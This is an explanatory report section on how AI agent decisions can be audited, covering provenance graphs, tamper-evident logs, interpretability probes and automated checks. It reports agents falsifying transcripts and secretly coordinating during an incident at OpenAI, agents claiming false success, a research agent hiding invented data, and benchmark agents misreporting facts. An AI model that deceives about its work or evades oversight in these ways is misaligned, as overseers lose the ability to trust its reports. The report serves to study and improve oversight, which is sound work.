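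Hidden reasoning limits where a replay can begin. If a provider returns a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, the investigator cannot remove thoughts about the email from it. The replay then has to start before the agent read the email, which makes each run longer, with more points where random variation can change the outcome.

### Experiments inside the model

Replay treats the model as a sealed device and changes only what goes in. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the activations, the numbers inside it, and commonly use these techniques:

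- A *probe* is a simple formula that recognises one thing from the activations. Researchers record activations from many examples, label each example, and find the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the labels.
- *Steering* pushes the activations in the direction that a probe has found, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active "features" from a large collection. Researchers then try to work out which concept each feature represents.
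- *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. If a model is answering "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower, researchers can copy in activations from a question about the Colosseum. A part of the model that changes the answer to "Rome" carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for many parts can trace a path, or *circuit*, from the question to the answer.

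A probe alone can show that information is present in the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Steering and patching test whether changing the activations changes the output, much as removing an email tests whether it influenced a booking.

Most successes of this kind come from short, fixed prompts. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues found in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) that earlier studies of sequential decisions used toy environments or static settings. In November they published tests on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that worked on live websites. At each step the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when looking for a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not available.

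A probe could often predict these errors before the agent had written the first token of its action. Given one invented action and one valid action, it gave the invented one a higher error score about 80% of the time. Steering at a slightly later point corrected as many as 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would reduce the number of invented actions in 1,000 steps from 326 to about 96.

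The intervention shows that the direction found by the probe affects the agent's choice, but it doesn't explain why the agent invents actions. The direction also reflected more than whether the agent was inventing an action. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same list of actions in a different format, steering lost much of its effect.

Attempts to trace the path were less successful. Strengthening or weakening the parts of the model that seemed most involved corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions, which suggests the computation is spread over many parts. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no features clearly connected to the errors. Patching was difficult because it needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, and an agent's runs soon differ in their pages, histories and tasks.

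The researchers corrupted the model's internal representation of the action list to see whether its choice depended on the list. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run, so it could identify the element from either the list or its own history.

These results cover one kind of error in one small model, so they are weak evidence of what developers can find inside their best models. Outsiders can run these experiments on recent open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, but they would need the developer's help to run them on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They could instead study an open-weight model doing the same task, but that model might reach the same decision in a different way.

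### Influence, support and the right decision

A replay can show that a source made a decision more likely, for one agent in one situation. Steering and patching can show that certain activations affect the decision, even when nobody knows what those activations represent. These experiments measure what influenced the decision, but not whether the evidence supported it.

The Hawaii agent was right to use the passage naming Linda Lingle even though it did not support the answer about her party, so influence without support is not always a fault. The chair's email is different because it gives the charity no reason to believe that Hall A is accessible. A passage can also support an answer without influencing it. The agent had read about Lingle's party at an early step, so a later passage confirming it made no difference.

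The listing for Hall A could pass both tests, because it influenced the booking and clearly described the hall as step-free. Replaying the run from its recorded pages would not reveal the broken lift, because none of those pages mentions it.

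## What must be recorded for a decision to be audited?

In an *audit*, someone reconstructs a decision from records to judge it and determine who was responsible. The auditor usually starts after the event, may be unable to run the agent again, and often works for someone other than the organisation that ran it.

### Why a log is not enough

Most agent software keeps a log, a list of events in the order they happened. The log for the hall booking might contain a search, a visit to the listing for Hall A and a completed booking form. An auditor could tell from this log that the agent opened the listing before it booked, but not whether the listing influenced the booking or gave a good reason for it.

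*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that a reviewer often works backwards from a claim, asking which file contains the evidence for it, which action produced that file, and whether anything checked it. With only a log, the reviewer has to trace these connections by hand, which takes longer as runs get longer.

### The provenance graph

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. In their survey of 71 works, Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a provenance graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. The items are of two kinds:

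- *Evidence units* have content that someone can compare with other content. Examples are a user's request, a web page, a memory entry and a claim in the final report.
- *Execution units* are events, such as a search or a tool call. Each has a start, an end, and a person or program that carried it out.

A log often puts a search and its results in a single entry. The graph separates them because checking when a search happened is a different task for an auditor from checking whether its results are true.

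There are nine types of link, in four families:

| Family | Links | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Support | *support*, *contradict*, *invalidate* | Compare the contents of the two items |
| Derivation | *derive* | Check whether one item's content is a reworked version of the other's |
| Cause | *trigger*, *depend on* | Usually, remove or change one item and run the agent again |
| Procedure | *use*, *generate*, *update* | Usually, read what the software recorded |

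Some of these relations are easy to confuse. Two items *contradict* each other if they cannot both be true, but this does not settle which one is wrong. A later notice that the lift has broken would *invalidate* the claim that Hall A is step-free. The agent should then stop relying on the claim, but the claim stays in the graph so that an auditor can see what the agent relied on. An error message may *trigger* a second attempt at the booking, meaning that the attempt would not have happened without the message. The date on the form may *depend on* an email, meaning that a different email would have led to a different date.

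Seven of the nine links adapt ideas from PROV-DM, a web standard from 2013. The other two, *support* and *contradict*, are new because the standard describes how people and programs produce things, not whether one thing is a reason to believe another.

The record needs separate links for the sources that influenced a decision and the evidence that supports a claim. With only one kind of link, an auditor couldn't distinguish the chair's email, which influenced the booking but didn't show that the hall was accessible, from the council's access register. A claim can also come from a source that doesn't support it, as when the agent writes "step-free throughout" based on a listing that promises step-free access only to the ground floor.

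### How much weight a link can bear

A graph can contain solid records next to guesses, so Wang and colleagues also label each link with its origin:

- The software records some links during the run, such as which pages it passed to the model. Anyone with the log can check these.
- A person or a model infers others afterwards, by comparing texts or replaying the run.
- The agent declares some itself, for example by citing a page.

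Declared links are the weakest, because an agent's citations and reasoning text can both be wrong about what supported or influenced its decision.

Even the most detailed logging will not produce a *support* or *depend on* link. Wang and colleagues recommend that organisations log each step rather than each token, and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on rules for judging support. The rules must set in advance how strong the evidence has to be, or two auditors could read the same page and disagree. Without replay, auditors can report what the agent read and did, but they should not claim that it would have decided differently without a particular source.

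For the charity's agent, these aims would require keeping:

- the text of every page as the agent received it, with the time, because the live page may change;
- the exact inputs and outputs of every tool call;
- the versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions;
- every summary, together with the text it replaced;
- saved states from which someone could restart the run;
- any approval that a person gave.

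### A graph for the supplier decision

In the supplier question from *DRNoise*, the records point to Brindle Components, and a false trade review names Orison Fabrication. Suppose that an agent retrieves the review, the vendor directory and a delivery log, and answers "Orison". It adds that all of Orison's March shipments arrived on time, and cites the delivery log. An auditor of this invented run could draw the following links:

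| Link | Origin |
|---|---|
| The search *generated* the three retrieved texts | Software record |
| The writing step *used* all three | Software record |
| The writing step *generated* the claim that Orison's shipments were on time | Software record |
| The delivery log *supports* that claim | The agent's citation |
| The claim *derives* from the review | The auditor's comparison of the wording |
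| The delivery log *contradicts* the claim | The auditor's reading of the log and directory |

The auditor starts from the answer, traces it back to the claim about punctual shipments, and opens the delivery log that the agent cited. The log lists suppliers only by code, and the directory gives Orison's code as V-18. One V-18 shipment arrived late, so the log doesn't support the claim, and this is the unsupported step. The *derive* link suggests where the claim actually came from.

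The answer also requires a valid safety certificate, but the auditor finds only the review. The agent never looked for a certificate record, so the auditor will notice the gap only if they have listed the certificate among the answer's requirements.

The review supports the answer under Wang and colleagues' definition, in which an item *supports* a claim if it would be a good reason to believe the claim, assuming the item's own content is true. A conclusion can therefore have *support* links all the way back and still rest on a false document. The auditor has to follow each path to its end and check whether anything confirms the last item. In this run, both conditions lead back to the review, which nobody checked.

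The graph still doesn't show that the review caused the wrong answer. The agent might have misread the delivery log and chosen Orison even without the review, so the auditor would need to replay the run with the review removed.

### Building the graph automatically

Nobody could draw such a graph by hand for a run with hundreds of tool calls. LEDGER, the program that Kim and colleagues built, constructs one while a coding agent works, without any changes to the agent. They tested it on OpenAI's Codex, where it works as follows:

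1. Codex sends out a notice at certain moments, such as before and after a tool call. LEDGER saves these notices and copies the session's transcript unchanged. The transcript is the main source, because the notices may miss some tools.
2. A conventional program sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other records, each linked to its original line. It flags missing or unfamiliar lines instead of silently dropping them.
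3. A language model groups these records into units of work, and the units into phases such as planning, inspecting and checking.
4. The model adds links to show, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim.

The first two steps preserve what the transcript contains. The last two are a model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues warn may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They treat the graph as a guide to the original records, not a replacement for them, and the reviewer can open those records from any item.

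In LEDGER, an *informs* link means that a result shaped a later step. Wang and colleagues would normally accept such a claim of influence only after a replay or similar test. LEDGER's model assigns the link by reading the records, so an auditor should treat the link as a lead to investigate.

The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies, both using GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked the daily pattern the agent reported to the tables and plot it was based on. The graph also showed that the analysis script had failed on its first run and that the agent had repaired it.

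In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message reported a single passing test run, but the graph showed both runs separately and what each had covered. A reviewer could therefore see how much the tests showed about the finished function. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with LEDGER, or whether it would build the same graph twice from one session.

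### What existing systems lack

Wang and colleagues identify three gaps in the work they surveyed:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several of its uses. Some check whether sources support claims, for example, and others block unsafe tool calls, but these abilities seldom come together.
- None of the 25 entries in their catalogue of benchmarks tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and claims to the final answer and any repair.
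- None of the descriptions of the systems they compared reports protection against someone altering the trace afterwards.

The survey started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed systems that fill these gaps. The researchers also assigned the ratings jointly, without an independent second coder.

The lack of benchmarks makes it difficult to judge a graph's quality. Two careful people may draw different graphs of the same run, for instance because they disagree about whether an available but unnecessary page counts as a dependency. Completeness is even harder to measure, since nobody can count unrecorded events. Wang and colleagues suggest using test runs in which a reference program records everything, so that researchers can compare other traces with that record.

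### Protecting the record

An organisation facing a complaint might have more reason to falsify its agent's log than an engineer debugging their own agent. If the charity sued the company that runs its booking agent, the company would be supplying the evidence against itself.

A *tamper-evident* log makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each new fingerprint covers both the latest record and the previous fingerprint:

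*L*ᵢ = *H*(*L*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *L*ᵢ is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the second record says "step-free, according to the listing", and someone later changes it to "step-free, verified". The second fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, notes that chaining alone would not stop an attacker from deleting the log or replacing it with a new chain. It therefore signs the latest fingerprint at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. Records made since the last deposit could still disappear unnoticed, so a high-risk robot might make a deposit after every sensitive action, and a low-risk simulation only at the end of each mission. If the operator is under suspicion,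 its own signature offers little protection, and the deposit must be somewhere the operator cannot reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain to anchor the audit trails of tool-using agents.

An *attested* record comes with evidence of which program produced it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes processors that can run a program in an isolated area, where nothing can interfere with it, and provide evidence of which code ran there. It also describes a method for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output.

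Attestation is less useful when the code is secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a verifier has to know what code the hardware attested. Otherwise, an outsider might learn only that a program with a certain fingerprint ran, not what the program does. One proposal is to have a language model inspect the secret code inside the sealed area and publish a score, but the outsider then relies on that model's judgement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting this hardware to language models as a significant engineering challenge, because the models need a lot of memory and do not always produce the same output from the same input.

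Neither kind of protection proves that a record is true or complete. A protected trace of the hall booking could show that the hall was listed as having step-free access when the agent read the page, which would help the charity if the owner later edited the listing. The trace could not show that the lift worked. If a person or model wrongly inferred that a page supported a claim, the protected record would preserve that mistake too.

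### How much do logs and code help an auditor?

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about the results.

The researchers invented a classification task and secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The researchers found that in these runs it had tested its method on part of the data or on data it had made up. In one Agent Laboratory run, the log recorded that the system had created its own dataset to save time, but the finished paper did not mention this.

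Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect four kinds of flaw:

- choosing unsuitable benchmarks, such as unusually easy ones;
- letting test data leak into training;
- misusing measures of performance;
- running many experiments and reporting only those with the best test results.

The sample for each flaw contained 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. A language model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

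| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows which data the system trained on. For selective reporting, the auditor detected 32% of the flawed projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. A paper contains only the experiments its author chose to report, so the auditor needs other records to find the rest.

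Some flaws, such as leaked test data, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The comparison also added the logs and code at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular flaw. At these rates, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 without it, so only about 22% of the flagged papers would have the flaw. A newer model might do better with the same logs and code, but no model could find an unreported experiment from the paper alone.

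### What outsiders could reconstruct at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outsiders reconstructing agents' behaviour is an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

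The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning text that providers normally withhold, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a shared message board. By matching the messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They could also follow tasks passed from one agent to another. The reasoning text helped explain why some agents had tried to alter their own transcripts. Those agents thought an automated scorer would read the transcripts to see how they had reached their answers, but the investigators understood that OpenAI had not set up such a check.

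Having two sets of records also let them estimate how much was missing, which they could not have done with a single log. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, because most of them lacked some of the agent's activity.

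How OpenAI selected the records also mattered. It first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report as they received more data. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

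Other gaps remained:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.
- They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could therefore report what its agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not replay its runs to test those reasons.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

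A tamper-evident log would not have exposed those entries, because they were already false when the software recorded them. But it could have helped show whether agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought material changes by agents were unlikely, but couldn't rule them out.

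Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues could not check everything manually, and say they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

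### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Text is cheap to store, but careless logging can multiply it. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the run contains *nk* tokens, but a log that saves the full context at every step contains

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If an agent takes 500 steps of 2,000 tokens each, without compaction, the run comes to 1 million tokens, but a log that saves the full input to every step comes to about 250 million. The software can avoid this by saving each item once and recording which items each step received. The resulting log is smaller and also a better record, because it contains the *use* links of a provenance graph.

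Privacy is harder to protect. A trace of the hall booking might include the chair's emails, the charity's payment details and notes about which guests use wheelchairs. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting records and deleting them after a set period. *AuthGuard-R* similarly advises operators to keep only the evidence that an investigation requires. But operators have to decide what to keep before they know what will go wrong, and they may remove details that an auditor needs.

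As a partial solution, Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the structure of the graph without disclosing its contents. An outsider could then detect that someone had deleted or reordered items, without seeing the emails. But someone would still have to read an email to judge whether it supported the booking.

Developers also keep some information secret. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' published report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The public cannot check this because it cannot read the transcripts.

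## Can automated checks catch these errors?

Outsiders spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing one incident. No organisation can do that for every decision its agents make, so most checking has to be automatic. A program can compare the result with the correct one, have a second model review the run, or apply fixed rules.

### Checking the result

τ-bench, a widely used set of tests for agents, simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program decides whether the agent succeeded, mainly by comparing the database with the state it should be in.

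An agent can reach the right state while breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, was published in March and assesses each run on four axes:

- *utility*, or whether the agent completed the task;
- *efficiency*, meaning the time, text and tool calls it used;
- *interaction quality*, or how well it served the customer;
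- *procedural integrity*, or whether it followed the rules and told the truth.

A successful run still counts as a success only if the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, reported data correctly, took the actions it claimed to have taken, respected the customer's instructions and answered every question. Three models attempted each task four times. GPT-5 was then given the policy and the correct outcome and judged the transcripts.

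| Model and setting | Success by the benchmark's test | Success with the six conditions | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

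In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member. When she asked to take the complaint further, the agent transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member and asked for an exception. As in the hall booking, the summary presented a claim as fact, and the colleague might well have paid her compensation she was not entitled to. The run still got full marks, because the benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged.

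These errors can also harm the customer. In a Kimi run, the agent booked the right flights but told the customer that one left at 5 pm, although the airline's system had returned a departure time of 23:00.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags. They report no similar check of the successes it passed, so the true share of violations could be higher. But the six conditions give an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden cancellation, so not every corrupt success is dangerous.

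A result check can also reject good work. In another run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulation ended before the agent could book it, so the run counted as a success. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the test's designers had not expected any change to the database.

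### Agents that report success after failing

Outside a benchmark, there is rarely a correct final database to compare the result with, so the agent's own report may be the only evidence of how the task went.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to verify 99.5% of their complete solutions, and when a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected.

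*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. For example, an airline agent might say it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

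The second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" at the end. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The models were older, and Advani left out two agent designs that recorded "success" every time.

Five models then tried to tell the false successes on τ²-bench from real ones. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the models the full task specification did not help.

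Confident wording misled the judges. When Advani compared false successes with runs in which the agent had admitted failure, the judges usually found the admitted failures more suspicious. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, which has no closing messages, and the judges there tended to take a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished.

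A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success, and scored 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in its training data. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes. In 1,000 runs containing 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs, of which about 50 would be false successes, and miss the other 20.

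Advani reports that the best judge caught 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but this figure is not comparable with the program's because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published results imply that they made up about 7% of the runs used to test the program and about 45% of those used to test the judge. If 45 runs in 100 are false successes, flagging ten runs can catch at most 22% of them. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

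The program detects wording that agents tend to use when they have failed, but it doesn't check whether a refund went through. Its score fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, and it needed 50 to 100 new examples of each kind to recover. Checking the refund would be more reliable. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can see whether a fix has worked, only 3% of failures were false successes. That is just 15 cases, and the tasks differ in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the low rate.

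### Finding the faulty step

Once someone knows that a run has failed, a model can try to find where it went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each run that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired.

In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip began recording nightly hotel prices at step 73 as if they covered two nights. It later checked the budget repeatedly and once corrected the amount for food and activities, but the hotel total stayed wrong. A reviewer had to trace the error back through all those checks.

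With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13% of runs, and a new method by Zhang and colleagues found it in 24%. The new method uses summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then compares their original text with earlier instructions to see whether the agent made the error or inherited it. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17% of the steps by reading the whole log at once and 30% with the new method. Kimi K3 did slightly better, at 31.5%.

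People also find this difficult. Two annotators marking the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of cases. A model that picks the "wrong" step may have found a real error that the annotators judged less important. But the test is easier than everyday monitoring in one way, because every run in it had failed.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

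A reviewer's agreement is good evidence only if the reviewer and the agent tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that two models each accept 10% of the false claims they read. If their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

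*F* is the share of false claims that both models accept, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0.3 in this example, *F* is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. If the two models always make the same mistakes, *F* is 10% because the second model catches no false claims that the first one misses.

The researchers had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

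Choosing a reviewer from a different developer helped very little. When the researchers used probes to read the models' judgements from their activations, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered more than whether the two models were related.

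Automated checks can catch some shared errors even when the right answer is unknown. The researchers asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true one, the test proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model's answers are consistent but wrong, so the test cannot prove that both models are mistaken.

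Adding more reviewers has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is approximately

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

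The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People had disagreed about many of the questions, so these error rates would not apply to simpler facts.

Mistakes that a model judge shares with the agent under review can also inflate the agent's rating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. In Epoch AI's November tests, models similarly preferred their own output to better human work.

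A reviewer from a different developer may still rely on the same sources. If it reads the outdated listing for Hall A, it will probably agree that the hall is step-free and reject the opposite claim, so asking it both ways would not reveal the problem. In the tests with planted documents, the agent that checked finished reports could retrieve the same false documents again.

### Does a second model find more errors?

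*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by one model with reviews by two, using 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new conversation, together found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

That result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of using different models. On the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new conversation. A second review in the conversation where Claude had written the piece scored lowest of the ten arrangements tested.

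The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, so an organisation that adds a second reviewer still shouldn't assume that work with no flagged errors is correct.

### Fixed checks

Ordinary code can settle some questions without a model. It can recalculate a bill, compare two dates or look up a record, and it gives the same answer every time. Benthall and Clark recommend such tests for critical values, like credit card numbers, where they enter and leave the system. They also recommend testing the whole process.

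*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added fixed checks to the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The booking tool will cancel a ticket even if the airline's policy forbids it, so the agent may get no warning that it has broken a rule. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures produced no error message.

The researchers wrote four checks that run before the agent changes a booking. One looks up the fare, the insurance, the time of booking and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the policy does not allow a cancellation, the check blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. With all four checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single, smaller test.

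Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's improvement came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so fixed checks need testing too. Blocking a wrong action also doesn't tell the agent what the right one is, and GPT-4o mini still succeeded in only a third of runs on the tasks where the checks intervened.

Fixed checks could have caught several of the errors described earlier:

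| Error | Possible check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 hospital contracts valued at $34 million each | Compare each value with the public database | Mistakes in the database |
| The guessed youth price at the aquarium | Require every price to appear on a page the agent retrieved | A real price for the wrong day |
| The late Rook Machining shipment | Compare scheduled and actual arrival times | Shipments missing from the records |
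| The invented West Ham match | Look up the club's past fixtures | False claims about a real match |
| The broken lift at Hall A | Look up the council's access register | A fault since the last update |

Whether an automated check catches an error depends on what it tests. Recomputing the aquarium total would confirm that the agent had multiplied correctly, but would not reveal that it had guessed a price. A check would catch the missing home address only if its author had thought to require one.

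A fixed check finds only the kinds of error it was written to find. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers made 24 faulty versions of six files of evidence about computer networks, for example by inserting an outdated snapshot. All 24 passed the system's existing checks, which had no rule against these faults. A new checker, written for the four kinds of fault in the test, rejected all 24 and accepted the six originals, but it would not detect other kinds of fault.

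### Which rules can code decide?

Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If code also checks materiality, perhaps by searching for the word "conflict", it will approve disclosures that nobody has assessed.

An organisation with thousands of rules might ask a model to sort those that code can settle from those that need judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested four models on this task. Of 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones code could settle, while Llama 3.1 70B classified 145 that way. On an agent's own rules, every model tended to make the riskier mistake of leaving matters of judgement to code, and did so on between 29% and 71% of the 24 conditions that needed judgement. These rates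 are approximate because another model supplied the reference answers.

Unanimity was more reliable, but the models still made some of the same errors. When all four classified a condition as one that code could settle, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations and 83% of the time on the agent's rules.

Rhodes therefore treats agreement only as a reason to write and test the check. The check's result must change when someone changes the relevant data, and the check may use only data that the agent cannot alter. For example, a rule requiring customer consent offers no protection if the agent can tick the consent box itself.

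*NOMOS* (2026) applies a similar principle in a system that turns written policies into fixed checks. The checks use facts from tool results and the user's statements, but never the agent's own claims. For the supposed Gold member, a check would also have to give the airline's record priority over the customer's word.

### Validating beliefs, forecasts and choices separately

An agent may make a bad decision because it misjudged the situation, predicted the consequences badly, chose poorly or pursued the wrong goal. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes testing for each of these errors separately. The approach comes from the theory of *partially observable Markov decision processes*, which describes how to act when the true state of the world is hidden.

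In the charity's case, the agent's belief might be that Hall A is 90% likely to be step-free. Its forecast would be how many guests could attend, and its choice would be which hall to book. The charity would also have to ask whether the agent was looking for the most accessible hall or the cheapest.

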